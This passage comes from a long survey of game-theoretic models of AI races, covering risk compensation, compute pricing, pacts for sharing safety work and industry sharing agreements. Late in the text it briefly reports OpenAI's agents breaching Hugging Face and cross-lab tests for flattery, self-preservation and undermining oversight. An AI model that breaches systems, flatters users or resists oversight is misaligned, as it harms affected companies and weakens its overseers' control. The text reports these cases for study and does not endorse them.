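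| Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 | Nothing, since stopping is final | Whether it has stopped, at once or after a delay | Pushing the frontier forward |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Nothing, since deployment is final | Whether it has deployed | The first deployment |
| Choi and colleagues | It can withdraw an unsafe system after one period | Whether a launched system was safe, but no test results | Each launch of an unsafe system |

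Transparency has a different effect in each game because firms see different things and can respond in different ways. Seeing a rival's progress supports pacing if a firm can still speed up in reply. The same information can lead the firm to sprint if the rival's next step would end the game. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm sees the result of an experiment its rival paid for, so it may prefer to wait. A proposal to make AI development more transparent therefore has to specify what developers would reveal and when.

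The models also differ in how much a pause reduces danger. In the July model by Fudenberg and Koh, all danger ends when both firms stop, but in their September model, a pause leaves existing systems in place, and the danger lasts until safety catches up with them. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger, with separate hazards for using a system and for moving to a stronger one. If most of the risk comes from systems already in use, firms that have gone far beyond the safety threshold gain little from stopping, which is why they keep racing in the September model.

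Choi and colleagues' results depend most on a firm being able to undo a launch. If it could not withdraw an unsafe system, it would learn nothing useful from its own early launch, and a monopolist would have no reason to launch early as an experiment. Their model also limits a disaster to one period and leaves the other firm unharmed and free to take over the market. This may fit a faulty commercial product but not the shared catastrophe in the other three papers.

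One of their recommendations conflicts with this assumption. They suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to weaken first-mover advantages. But a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

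## Safety work that every rival can use

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, safety advances at a fixed rate for everyone, regardless of who does the research. In practice, someone has to do the research and someone has to decide whether rivals may use the results. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the usual case for sharing, which is that joint safety work can reduce risk more than small improvements at each laboratory, and that it makes rivals less hostile and gives each a stake in the others' standards. But developers may respond to a safer technology by going faster, and if they go fast enough, better safety methods don't reduce risk.

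### A breakthrough that leaves the risk unchanged

In an August 2022 working paper, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this response with what they call the safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, a group of software engineers and researchers who study AI competition, turned the model into a web app. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems, though not all, and explain it to every relevant company and government, but the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

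Modeling Cooperation's answer is risk compensation. In its model, each company has a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more danger can build a more capable system, which is more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But a company can also exchange the extra safety for more performance, and it has good reason to do so if its rivals can do the same.

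People also take more risks when they wear seat belts or bicycle helmets. This risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but competition between companies can cancel all of it. Risk compensation can also occur without competition, and Modeling Cooperation expects it to be worse wherever a technology harms outsiders or lacks regulation. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because another party will bear the harm. In risk compensation, the same people bear the harm as before, but the harm has become less likely.

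### Two rivals with different safety knowledge

A small example with invented numbers, which comes from none of these papers, shows how the offset can be complete. Two rivals choose speeds v1 and v2, and they have safety knowledge k1 and k2. Each creates a hazard equal to its speed divided by its knowledge. Either can cause a disaster, so the chance of survival is

exp(−v1/k1 − v2/k2).

A rival's chance of winning is its share of the total speed. A safe victory is worth 1, while a defeat and a disaster are both worth 0, which means that enmity is 1. The first rival therefore expects

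v1/(v1 + v2) × exp(−v1/k1 − v2/k2).

If the first rival goes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by v2/(v1 + v2) percent and the chance of survival falls by v1/k1 percent. It stops speeding up when the two are equal:

v1/k1 = v2/(v1 + v2).

Each rival speeds up until the hazard it creates equals the other's chance of winning. The chances of winning add up to 1, so the hazards do too. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − e^−1, or about 63 percent, whatever k1 and k2 are.

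Dividing one rival's condition by the other's shows that v1/v2 is the square root of k1/k2. With k1 = 4 and k2 = 1, the leader chooses a speed of 1.33 and the laggard chooses 0.67. The leader wins two times in three and has an expected payoff of 0.245. The laggard creates two thirds of the hazard, although it moves at half the leader's speed.

If the leader shares its methods, both rivals have a knowledge level of 4 and choose a speed of 2. The risk is still 63 percent. The leader wins only half the time, so its expected payoff falls to 0.184, while the laggard's rises from 0.123 to 0.184.

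Better safety methods that both rivals can use do not reduce the danger in this model, because the odds of winning depend only on the rivals' relative speed, and the danger depends only on how fast they go relative to what they know. When a discovery doubles both rivals' knowledge, they can both double their speed and face the same odds and the same danger as before. This is true at any level of enmity.

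Sharing with a laggard also closes the gap between the rivals, which can raise the risk when enmity is lower. At an enmity of 0.5, sharing raises the risk in the example from 23 to 28 percent. Before sharing, the leader wins 74 percent of the time and has little to gain from more speed, but once the rivals are equal, both have a lot to gain from it. The friendlier relations that supporters of collaboration hope for could reverse this, but only if enmity fell below about 0.41. If enmity starts at 1, any fall helps. A fall to 0.8 would cut the risk after sharing from 63 to 49 percent, though all of that improvement would come from better relations rather than from the shared methods.

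### When speed cannot respond

Now suppose that neither rival can go faster than 1, perhaps because of a regulation or a shortage of chips. Without sharing, the leader would go faster if it could, so it chooses 1. The laggard's condition becomes v2 = 1/(1 + v2), which gives a speed of 0.62. The total hazard is 0.25 + 0.62, or about 0.87. With sharing, both rivals would choose 2 if they could, so both choose 1, and the total hazard is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5.

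| Speed limit | Methods shared? | Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.33 | 0.67 | 63% | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| None | Yes | 2 | 2 | 63% | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 1 | No | 1 | 0.62 | 58% | 0.259 | 0.160 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 39% | 0.303 | 0.303 |

The limit and sharing each make the other more useful. With the limit in place, sharing cuts the risk from 58 to 39 percent and makes both rivals better off, including the leader that shared its methods. The limit alone lowers the risk only from 63 to 58 percent.

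In this race, the limit must be below 2 to have any effect after the leader shares its methods. A limit of 1.5 would reduce the risk after sharing to 53 percent, but the leader's expected payoff would then be 0.236, compared with 0.245 if it kept its methods to itself.

The technology can also impose a limit. Modeling Cooperation defines a "performance boundary" as the level beyond which further performance gains are prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't turn a safety improvement into speed, so it always reduces risk. Companies below it can still trade safety for speed, and in one of the web app's charts, small safety gains don't reduce risk until companies reach the boundary. The example behaves the same way when the rivals have equal knowledge and each has a top speed of 1.

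| Knowledge of each rival | Speed of each rival | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 | 39% |
| 8 | 1 | 22% |

Modeling Cooperation points out that, oddly, safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies are already going as fast as they can, but cautious ones have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to make the cautious ones safer.

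Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model leaves out safety improvements that help researchers invent more capable systems. Such improvements could move the boundary. Some risk compensation would then return even among companies that had reached it, though probably less than among companies far below it.

### Buying safety and performance with the same compute

The rivals in the example choose only their speed. In reality they also decide how much to spend on safety, and a breakthrough may lead them to spend less. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include this decision. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, according to

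performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ.

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly each grows with compute. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. "Safety" here means the odds against a disaster, so a safety of 9 is a 90 percent chance that the developer doesn't cause one.

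A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, every developer can independently cause a disaster, and in an alternative version only the winner can. If the race is safe, the winner gets a prize of 1 and the losers get 0. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer may suffer an additional loss. Every developer pays for its compute whatever happens.

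Jensen and colleagues chose these formulas because experiments show that the performance of neural networks grows with compute in roughly this way. They acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety grows. They could not solve the model with algebra, so a computer program adjusts each developer's spending in response to the others' until no developer wants to change its own.

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a safety method that everyone can use raises A for every developer. Their paper focuses on prices and subsidies, but its equations also cover this case. One example has two identical developers, with α and β at 0.5, θ and B at 1, and no additional cost of disaster.

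| | Share of compute spent on safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough (A = 10) | 28% | 26% |
| After it (A = 20), if spending stayed the same | 28% | 14% |
| After it (A = 20), once developers adjust | 19% | 18% |

The developers offset a little under a third of the reduction in risk. The offset is only partial because a developer now has to buy more compute or take some away from safety to increase performance, whereas the rivals in the earlier example could speed up without giving anything up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the developers divide their compute in the same way, and the risk falls from 14 percent to 9 percent instead of 7 percent.

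### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Governments and cloud providers can influence the price of compute more easily than they can produce a safety breakthrough. If compute becomes cheaper for everyone and two identical developers each use four times as much for both safety and performance, their safety (the odds against a disaster) changes by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, those odds rise by 41 percent if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1 and fall by 29 percent if θ is 1.5.

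Developers will also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find that this doesn't change the direction of the effect. Among identical developers, cheaper compute improves safety if θ is below α/β and reduces it if θ is above α/β. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its abstract and derivation agree with the version given here.) If powerful systems are much harder to make safe than weak ones, cheaper chips therefore make the race more dangerous. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the research, describes this as another way to make the case for slowing AI development.

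No one yet knows which side of the line AI is on. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates with size, but these are weak evidence about the control of much stronger systems. The number of competitors may also matter. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk from AGI depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

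A discount on safety compute can lower the risk even when a discount on all compute would not. In the example with two identical developers, θ equals α/β, so cutting the price of all compute by three quarters has no effect on the risk. If a government instead paid three quarters of the price of safety compute alone, each developer could buy four times as much for the same money. Safety grows with the square root of that compute, so the effect would be the same as doubling A, and the risk would fall from 26 to 18 percent. Someone would have to verify that the subsidised chips were used for safety research. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* also favours discounts with conditions, such as a lower price for developers that pass a safety audit.

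An enormous subsidy for a single developer can reduce the risk of disaster even without conditions attached. If a disaster is worse for developers than simply losing the prize, the risk approaches zero as one developer's compute becomes almost free, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has no need to put performance before safety. The effect would be weaker if the developer wanted a powerful system sooner for reasons other than winning. A modest subsidy may increase the risk, because it can improve the recipient's performance without taking its rivals out of the race.

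Jensen and colleagues find that the best recipient of a modest subsidy depends on θ. They consider two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and a subsidy that halves the price for whoever receives it. When θ is fairly high, it is safer to subsidise the more productive developer, because a longer lead eases the pressure on it to cut corners. When θ is higher still, it is safest to subsidise neither. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the less productive one, which would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

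Helping the more careful developer is not reliably safer either. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the two developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. Helping the one that thinks it is harder is then better only if its rival thinks it is much easier. If the developers disagree instead about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one, because the more worried developer won't sacrifice as much safety to keep up, and the less worried one can put more effort into safety once it is ahead.

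Jensen and colleagues accept a claim when it holds at every set of parameter values they try, so these findings are weaker than theorems. They describe the results as robust observations about the model.

### When a safer system tempts more rivals to use it

In the models discussed so far, developers respond gradually to better methods. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, states have only a few options, so a small improvement in methods can make them switch from one to another, and the overall risk then jumps.

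In one chart from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, enmity is 0.3, the leader is one level of knowledge ahead, and the cautious version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Only the risk of the most powerful version varies. Solving the game with these settings gives the following results.

| Risk from deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
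|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and both deploy cautiously if the laggard catches up | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader deploys cautiously and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if the laggard catches up | 9.4% |
| 15% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 16% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

Research that lowered the first figure from 22 to 15 percent would make the race more than four times as dangerous. Lowering it further would reduce the risk, but even at 6 percent the risk would be higher than at 22 percent, when the technology was too dangerous to tempt anyone.

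When enmity is higher, smaller improvements in safety are enough to reduce risk. Very hostile states already deploy their most powerful versions even when these are quite dangerous, so a safety improvement lowers the risk without tempting them to deploy anything more powerful. Friendlier states hold back for longer, so an improvement has to be larger before it does more good than harm. The same pattern appears at the performance boundary, where improvements help most among companies that already show no restraint.

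Modeling Cooperation considers an overall increase in risk very unlikely in practice. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Risk also rises in Stafford and colleagues' model, where states choose among a few versions and the improvement makes only the boldest one safer. A method that made the cautious version safer would give states less reason to switch to a more powerful one, so the effect on risk depends on the kind of safety work that rivals receive as well as the amount.

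### How much would developers really give back?

All of these models assume that more safety means less performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lends this some support, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. But customers may also reward safety, an objection Brundage raised to the 2013 model. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe, and allow θ to be zero or negative for such cases. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that bear costs when the AI model they use is unsafe. These firms will pay more for access to a safer model, which gives the provider a commercial reason to invest in safety. Competition among the firms generally strengthens this incentive.

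The example with two rivals can include customers of this kind. Each rival's odds of winning are still proportional to its speed, but are now multiplied by e^(−b × its own hazard), where b measures how strongly customers avoid dangerous systems. For two rivals with equal knowledge, the total hazard is then 2/(2 + b). Setting b = 2 lowers the risk from 63 percent to 39 percent. Knowledge still doesn't appear in the formula, because the rivals continue to convert any new method they share into speed.

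Customers also pay mainly for protection from harm that would fall on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of the potential harm from AI affects third parties. Commercial demand is therefore more likely to reduce product faults than to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

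If a method improves both safety and performance, publishing it also shares some capability with rivals, which may speed up the race directly. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that when a safety test correlates closely with general capability, scores will probably rise as models improve, even without work aimed at safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise warns that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. A more accurate object classifier makes fewer mistakes, but it is also better at surveillance.

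Another objection is that developers may adjust their speeds slowly or incompletely. In the example without a speed limit, the risk would fall from 63 to 39 percent if the leader shared its methods and both rivals kept their old speeds. If they moved halfway to their new speeds, the risk would be 53 percent. Risk is lower during any delay between a safety improvement and the faster development that follows, which could be valuable if governments used the time to impose a speed limit.

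*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* examines whether people in a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the competition. If the competition matters most, a safer technology might change their behaviour less than an equilibrium calculation implies. But professional developers with risk assessments and large budgets may respond more to risk than volunteers in a short game.

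Complete offsetting also requires all the danger to come from speed. Suppose each rival in the example creates an additional hazard of 0.5/k by operating the systems it already has. Sharing doesn't change how the rivals choose their speeds, so the hazard from racing still adds up to 1, but the additional hazard falls from 0.625 to 0.25. The risk of disaster therefore falls from 80 to 71 percent. Gan, whose model includes both kinds of hazard, estimates that laboratories lose 26 to 34 percent of the gain from more productive safety research by racing faster. Faster safety progress can even make pacing easier to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh found.

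## Why a leader shares or withholds safety work

A developer that is ahead in safety research can decide whether to share its results with rivals. In the example with two rivals, sharing lowered the leader's expected payoff unless a speed limit applied to both. The choice depends on how much a rival's mistakes would hurt the leader and how much the shared methods would help the rival win.

Whether the leader shares also depends on who can cause a disaster, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. Its system works safely with probability 0.9 and its rival's with probability 0.6, and the leader has a method that would raise the rival's probability to 0.8. The table shows the largest drop in its chance of winning, in percentage points, that the leader would accept and still share the method.

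| Who can cause a disaster | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 6 | 0 |
| Either developer, independently | 42.5 | 17.5 |

When only the winner can cause a disaster, the rival's safety matters to the leader only if the leader loses, and not even then at an enmity of 1. When either developer can cause a disaster, the rival's accident would also ruin the leader's victory, so the leader will give up a lot to prevent it. These figures assume that the rival keeps its new level of safety. If the rival converts the whole improvement into speed, the leader gives up part of its chance of winning and gets nothing in return.

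### Reasons to keep safety work private

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post, lists reasons a laboratory might keep safety findings to itself. Business customers pay for reliability, so a method that makes a model behave better is a selling point. A laboratory that expects stricter laws may want to be the first to comply with them. Safety findings can also improve capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as an alignment technique and then made commercial chatbots possible.

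The post also gives motives for withholding work that have little to do with a rival's speed. If a laboratory publishes a safety method that is too expensive to use, it may be criticized for not using it. If it publishes a danger without a solution, it gets bad publicity. Race models leave these motives out, and a speed limit or a friendlier rival would not remove them.

According to the post, most unpublished safety work probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a good paper takes time, and much of the work is routine engineering. Some secrecy also protects the public, since a description of a successful attack on a released model would help other attackers.

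### A pact that trades discoveries for restraint

Stafford and Trager study a leader that trades its discoveries. In their model, two states can do AI research over many periods, and one starts with more discoveries than the other. Each period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1. It may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. At some unknown point, the next discovery at the frontier will be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a harm in every period.

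Earlier discoveries are useful too, especially to a state that has them to itself. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that alone has it and 0.45 to each state if both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research and so gives up its chance at the breakthrough. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant, but it keeps the breakthrough for itself. If the leader fails to share a discovery, or the laggard does any research, both states stop cooperating for good.

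A leader that breaks the pact keeps its discoveries to itself, but the laggard may then win the race, and its research may cause failures. A laggard that breaks the pact gains a chance at the breakthrough but must pay for its own research, do without the leader's discoveries and accept more failures.

The pact needs no outside enforcement because the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing stays credible. Under a cash deal, the leader may pull so far ahead that the laggard would not race even if the payments stopped, and the leader would then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, and a leader that foresees that will stop paying earlier still, until no deal is possible. Stafford and Trager find that cash deals fail in this way when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far away. In other cases cash works too, and sometimes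 only cash works.

### Why the gap has to be the right size

In the same example, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone needs 25 periods on average to make the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth -4. Each state's research causes failures that reduce both states' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per period. Solving the model gives each state's gain from keeping the pact instead of breaking it, in units of the cost of one period of research.

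| Gap in discoveries | Leader's gain from the pact | Laggard's gain from the pact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −4.1 | Race, because the laggard refuses |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Pact |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | Race, because the leader refuses |
| 4 | −1.2 | 7.8 | Race, because the leader refuses |

Stafford and Trager report the same pattern and call it the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one discovery behind won't give up because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. A leader three discoveries ahead will probably win anyway, so it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

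The pact in this example depends on the high cost of losing. If that cost falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts a pact at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from a race. Stafford and Trager conclude that higher stakes can make cooperation easier. But a higher cost does not always make a pact possible. At a cost of 2.5, no pact is possible at any gap under the same equations, because the laggard refuses when it is one discovery behind and the leader refuses at every larger gap. Stafford and Trager caution that some results for very small gaps may occur only because they measure knowledge in whole steps.

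A leader may still want a deal with a laggard that is hopelessly far behind. Under the model's payoffs, it will share if the laggard is still determined to do research and the harm the leader expects from that research is at least half the value of a discovery. In the example, the harm is 0.25 and half the value is 0.45, so the leader stops sharing when the laggard is that far behind. If the harm were 0.5, the leader would keep sharing at any distance to prevent the laggard's accidents. No deal is necessary when discoveries are worth so little that a distant laggard drops out by itself.

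Stafford and Trager also test whether the pact holds under secrecy, in two extensions that each hide only one side's actions. In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if something goes wrong. The laggard still gains nothing by cheating for some parameter values, for example when the breakthrough is far away or failures are very damaging. In the second, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. Bad luck can then end the pact, because a leader with nothing left to share looks the same as one that is cheating.

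In this model, the leader gives the laggard technology it has already tested, including knowledge of how to run it safely, in exchange for the laggard stopping its research. Stafford and Trager do not model investment in safety. A pure safety method would be a poor offer, since a laggard that had stopped its research would have little use for it. It could even weaken the pact by making the laggard's research less dangerous, which would give the leader less reason to keep sharing. The paper therefore supports trading useful technology for restraint, which is different from publishing safety methods. The model also leaves out any danger from the breakthrough itself, so the pact secures the leader's victory without making its final system safer.

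### The nuclear bargain

The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology safely and checks that they are not building weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

The first American and Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only banned the spread of weapons. Many other states objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The objectors included several states that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty obliged its members to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because these states were close enough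 to building a bomb to worry the superpowers but not so close that they would refuse a deal. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

How much of this restraint came from sharing is uncertain. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it helped some states outside the treaty. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that treaty members are less likely to start a weapons programme. Protection by a nuclear-armed ally gave some countries another reason to do without the bomb.

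The comparison between AI and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has another weakness, which Stafford and Trager treat as a simplification. The bomb already existed when the treaty was signed in 1968, so civilian assistance could bring a country closer to a known goal. In their model, the leader hasn't yet reached the breakthrough, and each transfer only stops the laggard from falling further behind the leader. The nuclear powers had already won their race, whereas the leader in the model shares partly to make sure it wins. The treaty also relied on inspections and security guarantees, which the basic model doesn't need.

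### Openness about safety and about capabilities

A leader can also publish its safety work and ask for nothing in return. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much about other things. He argues that outsiders may contribute more to safety than to capability, because developers get objective feedback on what their systems can do but can more easily deceive themselves about whether those systems are safe. Outside researchers may also be more willing to work on something that benefits everyone.

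Bostrom is more worried about openness in algorithms and source code, because it brings rivals closer together. Suppose a control method takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is complete. A leader whose lead is shorter than that would be overtaken if it used the method, or if it used one that made its system much slower. He has mixed views on openness about capabilities, which would help governments and the public prepare but might intensify the race.

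His condition covers leaks but not risk compensation, which can cancel the benefit of sharing even when the leader reveals only safety methods. The condition may also be hard to meet. If a control method depends on the details of one system, as in the six-month example, its developer may be unable to explain the method without describing the system.

A developer could be open now and become secretive when the race gets closer. Bostrom points out that this would undermine one of the main benefits of openness, which is that rivals have less reason to hurry if they trust that they will share in the results. They can't trust a policy that the developer may reverse at the critical moment.

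### What developers exchange

The main channel between large American developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

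The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. Members also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dangerous questions about biology and cybersecurity.

This is good evidence that sharing occurs, though it comes from the organisation that runs the exchange. The evidence that sharing lowers risk is much weaker. The update says the exchange supported firms' safety efforts, but it does not say how many warnings there were, give an example of a weakness that a member fixed, or compare members with firms outside the agreement. Measuring the effect on risk would also require checking whether firms used the improvements to release stronger models sooner. In the summer of 2026, when the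 agreement was more than a year old, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face (described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The exchange therefore did not prevent all such incidents, but the breach does not show how many there would have been without it.

Warnings about jailbreaks are probably among the easiest things to share. An attack on one developer's model may work on another's, and a warning gives a rival little help in building a stronger model. A warning about a dangerous capability also shows rivals how far the developer has got.

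Developers can also cooperate to keep others behind. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum in April 2026 to exchange ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. This protects the leaders' advantage, so it differs from giving safety methods to a laggard.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests for flattery of users, self-preservation, assistance with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. The tests used simulated situations, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini,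 were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, they used only publicly released ones, so neither had to reveal an unreleased system to its rival. Both published their findings, which gave outsiders an assessment of each company's models by the other. OpenAI (2025) notes that GPT-5, which it launched after the tests, flatters users less and makes fewer false statements. This doesn't show that Anthropic's tests caused the improvement, and better behaviour in simulations is only indirect evidence of lower risk in use.

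### New agreements and the law

Most race models assume that a leader is free to share its safety work, but competition law can make it cautious about doing so. Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow waiver from the US government to discuss safety and the pace of development together. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The Frontier Model Forum called for clearer legal frameworks and protections for sharing information in an issue brief (May 2026).

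The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, may help companies share safety work. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and the Center for AI Safety suggests this could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. So far, the accord's deadlines concern each company's internal work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates for hiring auditors, setting minimum standards for internal controls and convening board committees, but none for exchanging safety methods.

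OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said it would operate without government oversight and might start by early 2027. A common standard could limit how fast developers move if it required them to delay unsafe systems, but if it only spread good methods, developers could still use them to move faster.

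Some states have made similar promises in the Paris call for AI safety and security, a non-binding declaration of November 2026. Its signatories agreed to share information and give early warning of serious incidents. They also plan a public collection of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, so the declaration did not cover the two states most often cast as rivals in race models.

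### What developers hold back

Evidence of withholding comes mostly from individuals. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk. Both accounts may be accurate, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as abuse and hate speech. Another former employee, Steven Adler, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

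The post also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers told the post's author that they were largely free to publish safety work, but that teams weighed its usefulness against the effort. One mentioned a policy of publishing even at a commercial cost.

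These accounts show that laboratories keep some safety work private, but not how much of it would have helped a rival. Evidence of a competitive motive is clearer in the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues, whose 2025 research the post describes, interviewed people who worked on self-driving cars and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. This was one reason companies did not share crash data.

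A developer can let outsiders inspect private work without giving it to rivals. In late 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal material. ITPro reports that this can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation. The evaluators may find a danger that OpenAI has missed, but a rival with the same problem benefits only from what the evaluators publish or what OpenAI agrees to pass on.

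### Work that rivals could do together

Geopolitical rivals have more to fear from leaks than companies that share customers and a legal system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of research carry acceptable risks and finds that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: verification methods, which let one party check another's claims about its AI systems, and shared protocols for working safely.

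Safety protocols and verification methods are easier to separate from capability research than new training methods are. A protocol can specify when to test a system or report an accident without explaining how to build the system. Rivals can develop a verification method together and then use it on systems whose details they keep private, although a badly designed inspection could still reveal secrets.

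Better ways to verify a rival's progress also avoid much of the problem of risk compensation, because they make it easier to agree on a lower speed without changing the danger at each speed. In the September model by Fudenberg and Koh, verification would shorten the lag that tempts firms to race in secret. In Stafford and Trager's model, it would make possible some pacts that the laggard's hidden research would otherwise rule out. But verification supports restraint only if the rivals can gain from it, and a leader too far ahead to gain from a pact would refuse even one it could verify perfectly.

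## Publishing capability findings and adding competitors

A leader that publishes its capability findings helps its rivals catch up, and Bostrom worried that this would intensify a race. In a working paper of November 2026, Gan models the extreme case in which every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead of the others, and in the model they all slow almost to a halt. Gan also estimates how much more danger there is when three laboratories compete than when they share a speed limit, and what changes when a fourth joins.

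### How much compute to spend on research

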